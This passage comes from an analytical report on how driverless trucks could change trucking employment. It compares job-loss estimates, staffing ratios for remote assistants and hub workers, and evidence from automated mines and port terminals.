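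Mohan and Vaishnav also considered 50% growth, which lowers their estimate of lost driving hours from 94% to 89%. They explain that most of the extra hours would be on the highway too. But if the new freight had the same share of highway driving as the old, the loss would fall only to 91%, a gain of about three hours per 100 original hours rather than five. To reach 89%, the new freight would need about ten hours of local driving in every 100, perhaps because it travelled shorter distances. In either case, human drivers would recover only a small part of the lost work.

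They thought growth that large was unlikely, partly because freight often goes by rail for reasons other than cost or speed, such as its weight. They also equated 50% growth with a price elasticity of 5, which implies that freight prices fall by only 10%. That seems too cautious, because by their own figures labour makes up about 40% of the cost of trucking and the truck itself another 16%, and a driverless truck reduces both. If prices fell by 40%, an elasticity of 1.25 would be enough for 50% growth. One estimate they cite is that freight grows by about 1% for each 1% fall in cost, so the savings expected from hubs might increase freight by about 22% to 40%.

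Their other reason was that trucks already carry about 70% of American freight by weight, which limits how much they can take from railways, ships and aircraft. If trucks took all the rest, they would carry about 43% more. Any further growth would require people to buy more goods or companies to move the same goods more often.

Freight therefore cannot grow 17-fold, but 17 is also the least favourable figure for the developers. The table shows how much freight would have to grow on the two hypothetical trips under different counts of hours.

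| What counts as a driver's time | 210-mile trip | 1,200-mile trip |
|---|---|---|
| Driving and rest on the road | 4 times as much freight | 15.5 times |
| Driving only | 4 times | 10.5 times |
| Driving, plus 4 hours of loading and waiting | 1.6 times | 4.2 times |
| The same, if local drivers return from each trip empty | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |

The last row is based on the longer trip, on which a person now drives or waits for 25 hours. With hubs, local drivers would spend two hours delivering the trailer, two driving back without one, and four loading and waiting, for a total of eight. The trip takes about 3.1 times as many hours of a person's time today (25 ÷ 8).

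Freight would still have to triple on the longer trip. On the shorter one, it would have to grow by only about a third, which is possible. But companies have less reason to use hubs for a 210-mile trip, because they would have to swap trailers twice to save three hours of highway driving. Drop-and-hook would also cut the waiting time that makes the last two rows so favourable. The developers' claim could hold on some regional routes but is very unlikely to hold for long-haul trucking as a whole.

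### Uber's simulation

In February 2018, Uber made the best-known case that driverless trucks would create more local driving jobs. The economist Timothy Taylor explained in Conversable Economist's *Could Driverless Trucks Create More Trucking Jobs?* (2018) that a truck with a human driver is on the road for only about a third of the day. A driverless truck could run for two-thirds of the day or more. Uber argued that this would make freight, and therefore goods, cheaper, so people would buy more and companies would need more local drivers to move the goods.

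Overdrive reported that Uber expected close to a million jobs to shift from long-haul to local driving, and about 400,000 new driving jobs to appear, if a million driverless trucks were on the road. Taylor cited the scenario as an example of how complicated the effects of technology can be, but did not endorse it.

Uber's *Trucking Labor Analysis* (2018) contains the code and instructions for a model of how driverless trucks would affect drivers' employment. Uber used American data on wages and employment to estimate how the supply of drivers and the demand for them respond to pay, separately for long-haul and short-haul work. It then ran nine simulations of employment in each year to 2028, combining three rates of adoption with the assumption that a driverless truck does the work of two, three or five human drivers. Some versions also assumed that long-haul trucking would grow by 27% between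 2017 and 2028 for reasons unrelated to automation.

Uber set three adoption rates in advance, at 25%, 50% and 70% of the trucks then on the road, or between 500,000 and 1.5 million driverless trucks by 2028. Woodrow said these rates were deliberately aggressive and were not predictions. But they affect the result, because trucking companies would buy a million driverless trucks only if they had enough freight to fill them.

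If each of those million trucks does the work of two drivers, together they do the work of 2 million. *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy* (Taylor and Waschik, 2022) estimates that the United States has only about 540,000 long-haul drivers, so the scenario requires nearly four times as much long-haul freight as there is now. It also moves close to a million jobs out of long-haul driving, which is more than the paper's estimate of the whole long-haul workforce, so Uber must have used a much broader definition of long-haul.

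Whether that much freight would create 1.4 million local jobs depends on the length of the trips and on what counts as a driver's time. Mohan and Vaishnav estimate six hours on local roads for every 94 on the highway, so 2 million drivers' worth of highway work would need about 130,000 local drivers. Adding loading, waiting and empty return trips, as in the last row of the table above, raises the number to about 840,000 if every trip is like the 1,200-mile one, or 4 million if every trip is like the 210-mile one, which has six local hours for every three on the highway. Uber's total is therefore possible if enough of the trips are short and trucking companies can find nearly four times as much freight to carry.

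Cheaper goods could also lead to local deliveries that never pass through a hub. Land Line's *An Uber Fairy Tale* doubts there would be many. The magazine, which belongs to an association of owner-operators, cites government figures that transport makes up about 9% of the price of consumer goods, and a survey in which manufacturers thought driverless trucks could save them up to 25% of their trucking costs. Even if all transport were by truck and shops passed on the full saving, prices would fall by only about 2.25%.

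That argument leaves out freight that moves from rail to road, which could grow even if people bought no more goods. But the shift from rail is limited too, and Land Line's figures give no reason to think that freight could quadruple.

Experts who spoke to *The Atlantic* saw some merit in Uber's plan. Viscelli, for example, thought hubs could reduce congestion and save fuel. Doug Bloch, a Teamsters official, agreed that new local jobs would appear but doubted the total number of jobs would rise. The evidence on freight demand supports his doubt.

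### Comparing the estimates of job losses

Estimates of how many jobs driverless trucks will eliminate range from tens of thousands to more than a million. Much of the difference comes from which trips researchers assume the trucks can make.

| | Driving that trucks take over | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gittleman and Monaco | Hauls over 200 miles | Drivers at risk if freight does not grow | About 450,000 |
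| Mohan and Vaishnav | Highway part of trips over 150 miles, in some or all states | Long-haul jobs affected | 30,000 to more than 500,000 |
| Taylor and Waschik | 80% of hauls over 200 miles | Change in employment by 2050, after freight grows | 17–20% fewer jobs at trucking companies; 4–5% fewer in other firms' own trucking operations |
| Groshen and colleagues | Heavy trucks generally | Jobs lost once adoption is complete | 60–65% of heavy-truck driving jobs |

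Mohan and Vaishnav's range is so wide because both the percentage and the number of long-haul drivers are uncertain. It runs from 10% of 300,000 drivers to 94% of about 550,000.

Erica Groshen and colleagues (2019) combined simulations with advice from industry experts and estimated job losses of 60–65% among heavy-truck drivers, or roughly 1.1 to 1.2 million of the 1.85 million drivers in 2018. Only about a quarter of heavy trucks work on long hauls, so losses that large must include many drivers on shorter trips. The estimate applies to a more distant future, in which trucks no longer need people for local roads, so it does not contradict the lower figures for highway automation.

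Of the estimates in the table, only Catherine Taylor and Robert Waschik's includes a calculation of how much freight would grow. They used an economy-wide model, which finds the prices and quantities at which supply meets demand in every industry at once. In the model, companies start replacing their long-haul trucks with driverless ones in 2021, at a fast, medium or slow pace. They still need people for a fifth of the work, such as moving hazardous materials, valuable goods and cross-border freight.

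With automation, trucking companies would carry about 8% more freight by 2050 than without it, while rail output would be about 10% lower. Trucking companies would need about 24% less labour per unit of freight, so their employment would be about 18% lower (1.08 × 0.76 ≈ 0.82). If they would otherwise have kept their 2019 workforce of 1.52 million, a fall in the 17–20% range would mean 260,000 to 300,000 fewer jobs.

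The 8% growth in freight may be too high. Taylor and Waschik assumed that driverless trucks would cut capital costs by 45%, using a McKinsey estimate of savings in the total cost of owning a truck. Such totals usually include the driver's pay. The model already deducts that pay separately, so it may count some of the savings twice. That would make freight too cheap in the model and exaggerate the growth in demand.

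*Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* acknowledges that its model leaves out any extra local driving between hubs and customers. Including this driving would reduce the estimated job losses, though only slightly if local roads account for six hours in every 100.

Taylor and Waschik's most optimistic finding is that slow or medium adoption of automation would cause no layoffs. With fast adoption, companies would lay off drivers for five years in the early 2030s, at a peak of almost 10,000 a year. The other jobs would disappear as drivers quit or retired.

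This result depends on how fast companies replace trucks and how fast drivers leave the occupation. Trucks last about nine years in the model, so companies replace about a ninth of them each year. Since only 80% of the work can be automated, at most about 9% of the original driving jobs can disappear in a year, while 10.5% of drivers leave the occupation. The turnover of nearly 100% often quoted for long-haul trucking also counts drivers who move from one company to another.

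In a hypothetical fleet with 100 drivers, about ten leave in the first year and no more than nine jobs disappear, so no one has to be laid off. But when only 50 drivers remain, about five leave each year, while new driverless trucks can still replace up to nine. Layoffs therefore begin only after the number of drivers has fallen, and only if companies are still buying driverless trucks quickly. Growth in freight reduces the layoffs.

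Telephone companies also had high turnover before they installed dial switching, and operators still fared worse in cities that adopted it. The model's national averages can hide the same problem. A company that automates its whole fleet in two years may lay off many drivers even if the industry is hiring.

Taylor and Waschik concluded that long-haul drivers who lost their jobs "should always be able to find employment" in short-haul trucking, because about 138,000 short-haul drivers leave the occupation each year. Those departures would create enough vacancies even in the worst year of the fast scenario. But without driverless trucks, other people would have filled most of those vacancies. When long-haul drivers take them, newcomers lose the chance to enter trucking, much as young Germans in areas with more robots lost the chance of a factory job.

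## The jobs that driverless trucks create, and how many per truck

A driverless truck still needs people to inspect it, couple its trailers, repair its sensors and help it when it gets stuck. The number of these jobs depends on how many trucks each worker can look after. Companies publish little about this ratio, and their fleets are still too small for today's staffing to be a good guide to what larger fleets would need.

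### Driverless trucks in December 2026

Aurora, which runs the driverless service between Dallas and Houston, passed 250,000 driverless miles in January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reported that the total had reached 440,000 by June.

Aurora's driverless fleet still carried very little freight. It added 190,000 miles in roughly five months, or 38,000 a month. Aurora (2025) told investors that its busiest truck had covered nearly 18,000 miles in a month, twice the industry average, which implies that an ordinary truck covers about 9,000. The whole fleet was therefore doing the work of about four ordinary trucks.

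Most of those miles probably saved no labour either, because somebody still spent a working day in the cab. Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked Aurora to keep an observer in any truck Paccar supplied, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. Aurora's managers said on an investor call, which MarketBeat summarised in February 2026, that the observer does not operate the truck and has no responsibility to do so. Such a truck is therefore driverless in the sense used here.

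In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, built by International, with nobody behind the wheel. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that their sensors and computers should last a million miles and cost at most half as much as the previous set. The trucks first ran between Dallas and Houston, and Aurora plans to use them on all ten of its driverless routes across the southern states.

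Aurora wants more than 200 trucks running without observers by the end of 2026. Roush, which fits the equipment, aims to be equipping trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The largest known customer is the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines, whose deal covers 500 trucks. The deal is a memorandum of understanding for 2027 and 2028, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026).

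If each new truck did the highway work of two drivers, 1,000 trucks would take over the work of 2,000 drivers a year. That is about 0.4% of the 540,000 long-haul drivers Taylor and Waschik estimate there are, and many times that number leave the occupation every year anyway.

Kodiak had not begun its long-haul service by 1 December, when *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the company as nearing its highway debut. In late September, its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run with a safety observer on board who did not take control (*Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026).

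Kodiak plans to start driverless highway trucking by the end of the year, beginning with freight for IKEA, and its readiness score was 99% at the end of October, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). The score measures how much of the safety case is complete (Kodiak AI, 2026), not how safely the trucks drive.

Kodiak already runs a driverless business away from the highway. By the end of September, 37 customer trucks in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, had worked about 58,000 paid hours with nobody in the cab. One person working 40 hours a week would take about 28 years to work that long. In October Kodiak also signed an agreement covering 75 more trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026).

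### Remote assistants

The most detailed account of any of the new jobs comes from a Senate inquiry. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Aurora was the only one of the seven running driverless heavy trucks.

Aurora employs its remote assistants in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh (Aurora, 2026). A truck sends them a request when it meets something that needs human judgement, such as an unusual road closure. The assistant offers information or advice, and the truck's software follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. The assistant cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers, the truck should be able to reach safety by itself, for example by leaving the freeway.

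Assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, four days one week and three the next, for an average of 42 hours a week. Aurora restricts phone use and irrelevant conversation in the control room, and tells staff to leave their desks during breaks.

Applicants for the assistant job at Aurora need an ordinary driving licence, at least five years of driving history, a clean record and a negative drug test. Aurora then trains them with classes, time watching experienced staff, supervised practice and assessments. Some assistants hold commercial licences and used to drive Aurora's trucks, but the job does not require a commercial licence. Aurora told Markey that assistants can receive a bonus, shares and benefits, but did not give their salary.

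Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a similar job in its reply to Markey. For the simplest requests, an assistant checks whether a car is occupied or clean, and for harder ones, suggests a path around an obstacle. Each exchange usually lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car. Waymo judges assistants on accuracy and speed, much as a call centre might. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

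It is debatable whether this is a technician's job. The assistants monitor technical equipment but do not diagnose or repair it, and they mostly contribute an ordinary driver's understanding of the road. In Autor and Thompson's terms, more people can qualify for work that needs an ordinary licence than a commercial one, and that tends to hold down pay.

### Technicians, inspectors, hub workers and roadside crews

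Sensor and vehicle technicians are the closest match to the technicians in automated factories. Aurora has set up an apprenticeship with On the Road Garage, a training group in Dallas. It covers advanced diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair, and leads towards industry credentials. Calibration means making sure each camera, radar or laser sensor measures accurately from its place on the truck. A technician might do this after replacing a sensor or repairing the part of the cab that holds it.

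Ordinary mechanics would still look after engines, tyres and brakes, but this would add few jobs. A truck that covers twice the usual distance needs about twice the maintenance, but it does the work of two trucks, so total maintenance stays about the same. Only the upkeep of the sensors and computers adds work.

A pre-trip inspector takes over a task that drivers do now. The inspector checks the brakes, tyres, lights and load, and makes sure the sensors are clean. If each inspection took 45 minutes, one person could do about ten in an eight-hour shift. Truck drivers already have the skills for this job, except for knowing what a damaged or dirty sensor looks like.

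Hub workers couple and uncouple trailers, connect the air and electrical lines, refuel the trucks and direct them around the yard. In a small yard, they could also do the inspections. The hub can be some distance from the highway. In Houston, Aurora's trucks drive 7 miles on other roads to and from the hub, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), so some local driving is already automated.

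Roadside crews go to trucks that cannot continue. Their work ranges from changing a tyre to restarting or replacing a failed computer, so they include both ordinary mechanics and specialist technicians. Robotaxi companies can avoid some of these visits by moving a stranded car remotely. Tesla's remote staff may drive one at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, though it had never used the tool outside training. Aurora's trucks cannot be driven remotely, so someone has to go to them.

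Who employs these workers will depend on how developers sell the technology. Aurora now runs and insures its own trucks and charges for carrying the freight. CFi.CN reports that from 2027 Aurora plans to move customers towards a subscription, under which the carrier buys and manages the trucks. Carriers such as Hirschbach would then employ most of the inspectors, hub workers and mechanics, while Aurora would presumably keep the remote assistants.

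### A staffing formula

Filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, because a week has 168 hours (168 ÷ 40). With Aurora's 42-hour average, it takes four people, two on days and two on nights. Holidays and sickness raise both figures. If one remote assistant on duty can serve 10 trucks, each truck needs 0.42 of a control-room worker working 40 hours a week.

Adding the other jobs gives:

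workers per truck = 4.2 ÷ *R* + 4.2 ÷ *S* + *T* + (*n* × *h*) ÷ 40

Here *R* is the number of trucks per remote post, *S* the number of trucks per roadside post, *T* the number of extra technicians per truck, *n* the number of trips a truck makes each week, and *h* the hours of hub work and inspection per trip.

A truck that drives 4,200 miles a week, the pace of Aurora's busiest, would be moving for 70 hours a week at 60 miles an hour, or 10 hours a day. If it drove only the highway part of the two invented trips used earlier, it would cover 180 of the short trip's 210 miles or 1,140 of the long trip's 1,200. It could therefore make about 23 short trips a week or fewer than four long ones.

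The assumptions in this table are illustrative.

| New work | Assumption | Workers per truck, short trips | Workers per truck, long trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | One post for 10 trucks | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Sensor and computer upkeep | One extra technician for 10 trucks | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Roadside response | One post for 100 trucks | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Inspection and hub work | 1.5 hours per trip, both ends together | 0.88 | 0.14 |
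| Total | | 1.44 | 0.70 |

This truck covers as much distance as two ordinary trucks, so it replaces about two drivers if each ordinary truck has one. For every hundred drivers replaced, the short route would create 72 new jobs and the long route 35. Hirschbach's 500 trucks would do the highway work of about 1,000 drivers and need between 350 and 720 other workers.

The gap between the two routes comes entirely from the hubs. A remote assistant's workload depends on how often trucks need help, but hub workers are needed every time a trailer arrives. On the short route, inspection and hub work make up about 60% of the new jobs, and most of that work is not technical. The short-route fleet therefore creates the most jobs per driver replaced but has the smallest share of technicians.

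The formula leaves out the people who make and install the equipment, but they add little per truck. If installation takes 200 hours of work and the equipment lasts a million miles, or more than four and a half years at 4,200 miles a week, installation adds about 0.02 of a worker per truck. Developers also employ many engineers, but they do not need twice as many to write software for twice as many trucks.

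### How many vehicles a remote assistant can serve

The best figure for remote assistance comes from driverless cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 294 people working 40 hours a week, or about a tenth of a worker per car.

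About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, so there is only about one American job for every 20 cars. Staff in the Philippines need a local driving licence and good English, and the senior team that handles serious incidents is entirely in the United States. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that none of the other six companies uses remote staff abroad. But the work can clearly be moved overseas, unlike driving a truck in Texas.

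Applying Waymo's ratio directly to trucks would probably underestimate the number of jobs, because trucks drive more miles. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 1,300 each, compared with 4,200 for the truck in the example. Each remote post at Waymo covers about 57,000 miles a week. If trucks needed help as often per mile as the taxis do, one post could serve about 14 trucks, and each truck would need 0.31 of a remote worker.

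Either figure could be wrong for trucks. Highways have fewer double-parked vans and confusing junctions than city streets, so a truck should need less help per mile. But a stopped truck is more dangerous and harder to move than a stopped car, so a company may want more assistants waiting so that they can respond faster. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen as its software improved, and that it would adjust its staffing accordingly.

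Actual request rates would settle the matter, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. His office wanted the figures mainly to judge how independent the vehicles are, and it called for clear safety benchmarks for remote assistance. Such benchmarks could create more jobs, for instance by limiting how many vehicles each person may serve. In one case the office cites, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey also had national security and privacy concerns, which might lead to rules on where the staff can work.

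Small fleets need far more staff per vehicle than Waymo does. A single truck that runs day and night needs somebody on duty at all times, and so does a fleet of ten. In the first half of 2026, Aurora's driverless trucks did the work of about four ordinary ones, so staffing one remote post around the clock would have taken about as many people as the trucks replaced. Staffing ratios from these early years will therefore make driverless trucking look better for employment than it is likely to be with thousands of trucks.

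Remote assistants are also only a small part of Waymo's support staff. Waymo told Markey that its expansion is creating thousands of American jobs for mechanics, professional drivers and operations experts. With a fleet of about 3,000 cars, "thousands" could mean one job per car or more. But some of these people test the technology in new cities or build depots, and that work declines once a service is established. Taxis, unlike trucks, also need cleaning between passengers. Still, the figure is a good reason not to judge employment by the control room alone, and to think that the table's small allowance for technicians may be too low.

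### Remote driving

The number of jobs would be much higher if someone had to drive the trucks from an office. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) used a computer model of Dutch freight to generate truck journeys in the province of South Holland, then simulated a centre whose staff drove the trucks remotely.

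In the simulation, a truck needs a remote driver when it has finished loading. If all the drivers are busy, the truck joins a queue. Otherwise a driver steers it to the next stop and is free again while it loads or unloads. Some drivers must also rest after a maximum number of hours.

The centre never needed more than 0.6 remote drivers per truck to avoid all delays, and 0.4 was enough if small delays were acceptable. It needed fewer drivers than trucks only because trucks spent some of their time standing still; each moving truck still had its own driver. The simulation left out drivers' other work, such as handling cargo, which a company would have to pay other people to do.

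Remote driving would save less labour on long-haul trucks that run most of the day, because they spend less time standing still. Even with 0.4 remote drivers on duty per truck around the clock, each truck would need about 1.7 workers (4.2 × 0.4), compared with 0.31 for remote assistance at Waymo's rate per mile. Most driving jobs would remain if drivers moved from the cab to an office, but would disappear if the software could drive by itself and needed only occasional advice.

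### When the new jobs would equal the old ones

The formula can also show how few trucks each remote post would have to serve for the new jobs to match the old ones. The next table keeps the earlier assumptions for technicians, roadside crews and hubs, but varies how much the truck is used. The last column converts Waymo's figures at 57,000 miles a week per post.

| How much the truck drives | Drivers replaced | Trucks per post for equal jobs, long trips | Trucks per post for equal jobs, short trips | Trucks per post at Waymo's rate |
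|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 miles a week, like an ordinary truck | 1 | 5.3 | 10 | 27 |
| 4,200 miles, like Aurora's busiest | 2 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 14 |
| 8,400 miles, or 20 hours a day | 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 7 |

On long trips with a truck like Aurora's busiest, there would be as many new jobs as old ones only if each remote post served no more than two or three trucks. At Waymo's rate, each post would serve about 14. In every row, matching the old number of jobs would take at least two and a half times as many remote assistants as Waymo's figures suggest.

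Driverless trucks are most likely to support as many jobs as they replace on short routes with slow hubs. At Waymo's rate per mile, a truck making 23 short trips a week would do so if each trip took 2.7 hours of hub work instead of 1.5. That is possible, particularly in the first few years. On the long route, each trip would have to take nearly 17 hours of hub work, which is not possible.

Carriers also have a financial reason to avoid such high staffing. Aurora hopes to charge at least $0.85 a mile for its subscription, according to CFi.CN, or about $184,000 a year for a truck that drives 18,000 miles a month. A carrier that employed as many people as before, at the same pay, would save nothing on wages, so revenue from each truck's extra miles, or savings on things like fuel, would have to cover the whole fee.

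Even so, driverless trucks could create more technical jobs per job lost than factories did. The trucks in the first staffing table create about 28 technical jobs for every hundred drivers replaced, counting remote assistants but not hub staff. American factories added about six machinery mechanics for every hundred jobs lost, although imports caused many of those losses. The trucking figure is close to the ratio of new jobs to lost ones in Seger's article, but it depends heavily on how many trucks each remote post covers. It falls to about 12 with one post for every 43 trucks, the ratio for Waymo's cars.

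### Keeping a driver on board

Some kinds of automation leave a person in the truck, and Aurora's observers are the clearest example. A truck that moves for 70 hours a week needs about 1.75 observers. Together with the remote, technical and hub staff, they outnumber the two drivers the truck replaces, so it creates jobs overall. But no carrier would want to pay for that arrangement for long, and Aurora designed its new trucks to run without observers.

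Supervising a partly automated truck could be a more lasting job. Every truck at Level 2 or Level 3 still needs a driver. Kodiak already hauls freight for carriers such as J.B. Hunt and Werner with a safety driver in the cab.

If the truck can handle the whole highway leg by itself, the driver could sleep on board while it keeps going, though whether that counts as rest is a legal question. The 1,200-mile trip now takes 31 operator-hours, including 10 hours parked for rest. Without the stop, it would take 21, so the same number of drivers could move about 50% more freight. Carriers would need fewer drivers for the same freight, even with one in every truck.

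In a human-led platoon, one driver leads a group of trucks, and the ones behind follow with nobody on board. The driver's highway hours are divided among all the trucks in the group. The next table applies this to the two invented trips, on the assumption that each trailer still needs its own driver on local roads and that the whole platoon stops when its leader rests.

| Arrangement | Operator-hours per truckload, 210-mile trip | Operator-hours per truckload, 1,200-mile trip |
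|---|---|---|
| One driver per truck, as now | 4 | 31 |
| One driver per truck, who rests while it drives | 4 | 21 |
| Platoon of two trucks | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| Platoon of four trucks | 1.75 | 9.25 |
| Driverless truck between hubs | 1 | 2 |

A platoon of two cuts driver hours on the long trip by nearly half, and a platoon of four cuts them by 70%. Real savings would be smaller, because the trucks have to leave together and go the same way, so some would wait for others. Platoons also cannot run through the night unless a second driver takes over the lead. Even so, a rule or technology that keeps human drivers on the highway may not keep many of them.

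A 2026 white paper from the University of California, Davis, *Autonomous Trucking*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. D'Agostino and Fuller reviewed research and interviewed experts on driverless trucks, platoons and systems that assist a driver. They concluded that in all three cases people will continue to design, test, supervise and maintain the trucks. They call the resulting jobs, which are done before the trip, on the road and at a distance, "durable labor categories". An earlier draft drew on 18 interviews with people from industry, labour and government, according to the UC Davis MoSAIC Initiative's *Autonomous Trucking*.

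The finding is persuasive about which kinds of work will last. Aurora already employs remote assistants, and people will still have to inspect trucks because brakes will still wear out. But the finding does not establish how many people will do this work. Cities that switched to dial telephones still needed operators, but far fewer young women had the job. Remote assistants could likewise be needed for decades, whether each one serves two trucks or 43.

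D'Agostino and Fuller also expect partial automation to spread faster than driverless trucks. If they are right, most trucks with new automation in the next few years will still have a driver in the cab. They think partial automation could make driving safer and persuade more drivers to stay in the occupation.

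## What happened to drivers in mines, ports and metros

Driverless highway trucks are too few and too new to show what happens to the drivers they replace, but some mines, ports and metros automated their vehicles years ago. Iron ore mines in Western Australia began using driverless haul trucks in the late 2000s, two container terminals in southern California automated their yards in the 2010s, and the Paris metro converted one of its busiest lines to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012. Most of the drivers seem to have kept a job with the same employer, but there is much less evidence that they became technicians.

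### Haul trucks in the Pilbara

The Pilbara is a remote region north of Perth where Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue dig iron ore from open pits. A haul truck driver there takes rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump, then returns for another load. The trucks can carry 300 tonnes and run on private roads.

BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes how driverless trucks work at Rio Tinto's mines. The trucks follow set routes and stop for obstacles such as fallen rocks. Any other vehicle entering the area must carry precise GPS and log on to the same system, so the trucks can slow down or stop around it. Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 km away, watch more than 360 driverless trucks, which make up 84% of the fleet. There is about one controller for every 25 trucks.

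That ratio leaves few control-room jobs. A truck that runs day and night needs 4.2 drivers working 40 hours a week, the same number as a remote assistant's post. Twenty-five trucks therefore need about 105 drivers or 4.2 controllers, which is about four controllers for every hundred drivers. The whole fleet would need about 60 controllers in place of 1,500 drivers.

An older job count suggests this arithmetic is roughly right. OECD's *How can automation contribute to energy efficiency and reduced environmental impact* (2018) reports a reduction of about 200 jobs at two Rio Tinto mines that converted existing trucks, but gives no source for the number. Conversions then under way were due to raise the driverless share of a fleet of almost 400 trucks from 20% to 30%, an increase of about 40 trucks. If these were the trucks at the two mines, each conversion removed about five jobs, which is close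 to 4.2 drivers per truck plus cover for holidays and sickness.

The OECD also reported that Rio Tinto's 16 mines would lose 500 jobs, about 4% of the company's workforce in the region. At five jobs a truck, that is only 100 trucks, and the company now has more than 360. Some of those trucks may have been driverless from the day they arrived, in which case they prevented new driving jobs but did not remove existing ones.

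This helps explain Rio Tinto's claim that nobody has lost a job because of automation. According to the company, some drivers became controllers, others learned to operate excavators, loaders and bulldozers, and others drove ordinary trucks at different mines. The BBC met a former driller who now directs driverless drills from Perth, away from the dust and closer to family.

Of these new jobs, only the controller's is technical in the sense used here. An excavator operator is still a production worker. Even if Rio Tinto had filled every controller's post with a former driver, only about one driver in 25 could have become a controller. The mines are therefore good evidence that a large employer can find other work for its drivers, but they give little reason to expect that work to be technical.

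Maintenance probably did not make up the difference. According to the OECD, driverless trucks ran about 1,000 hours more than ordinary ones in 2016, which means more wear. But the OECD also cites an estimate that automation cuts maintenance costs by up to 8%, because the trucks stop and manoeuvre less. In 2017 Rio Tinto promised A$2 million for courses in subjects such as robotics and data analysis, which it developed with the state government and a technical college. The OECD does not report how many drivers took them.

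### Retraining claims and redundancies

Fortescue's retraining figure is much larger. *Driverless truck rollout complete at multiple metal mines*, from the trade site QMEB, reports that the company trained around 3,000 people as it expanded its driverless fleet to 183 trucks, and that thousands of affected workers moved to new roles.

Most of those 3,000 people cannot have been drivers whose trucks were automated, because 183 trucks, at 4.2 drivers each, need only about 770 drivers. Fortescue also connected some 900 excavators, loaders, light vehicles and other machines to the system, and the people who use them needed training to work around driverless trucks, which is useful but does not give them a new occupation.

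BHP's experience suggests that redeployment becomes harder as automation nears completion. In late August 2026 the company told staff at its Mining Area C that it would make some of them redundant as driverless trucks took over the last part of the mine. Rauso reports in *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine* that industry sources put the number at up to about 10% of the mine's 1,596 workers, or about 160 people, before subtracting anyone who finds another job within BHP. The company said it would give priority to finding new roles for the affected workers.

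These redundancies came after a year of record iron ore production, so growing output did not protect every job. BHP had also just cut up to two dozen trainers, supervisors and office staff at an academy in Perth that teaches trades such as heavy diesel mechanics. In October, MiningMX's *BHP to cut 300 iron ore jobs in Australia as costs mount* (2026) reported a further 300 job cuts in Western Australia. MiningMX attributes those cuts to lower ore prices and higher fuel and shipping costs, which are unrelated to driverless trucks, but they still leave BHP with fewer vacancies to offer drivers.

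Many drivers moved to machines that still need an operator, but Komatsu and Caterpillar are now developing excavators, loaders and bulldozers that work without one. Shane Roulstone, who coordinates an alliance of mining unions in the Pilbara, told the BBC that he expected fewer options for redeployment, followed by job losses. An Australian skills body expects the number of truck drivers to fall by more than 10% by 2028, according to the trade magazine MINE.

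### Automated terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach

At a conventional container terminal, some dockworkers drive the vehicles that carry containers between the ship and the storage yard, and others sit in the cranes that stack them. Two terminals in the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated much of this work. TraPac, in Los Angeles, introduced its first automated equipment in 2014, and Long Beach Container Terminal (LBCT) completed a larger project in 2016.

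People still operate the cranes that unload ships. At TraPac, people also lower containers the last few feet onto trucks and trains, and a few dozen staff monitor the terminal from control rooms, according to *The Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Safety and Safety Culture* (Sherry and Ratner, 2025). LAist reported that four people can control all 48 yard cranes at once at Long Beach Container Terminal (LBCT).

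Two studies of these terminals appeared in the spring and summer of 2022, while dockworkers and employers were negotiating a new contract. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, commissioned the first. Nacht and Henry (2022), in *Terminal Automation in Southern California*, found that paid hours at the two automated terminals rose 31.5% between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% at the ports' other terminals. They concluded that automation had increased the demand for dockworkers.

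The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents the dockworkers, paid for the second study, *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022). It estimated that automation eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs at the same two terminals in both 2020 and 2021. Each figure is the total work missing that year, so the two should not be added together.

### How both studies can be right

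The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both relied on the employers' records. The union's study, published by a research group called the Economic Roundtable, used more than 25 million shift records from the Pacific Maritime Association. The studies differ because they compared 2021 with different baselines.

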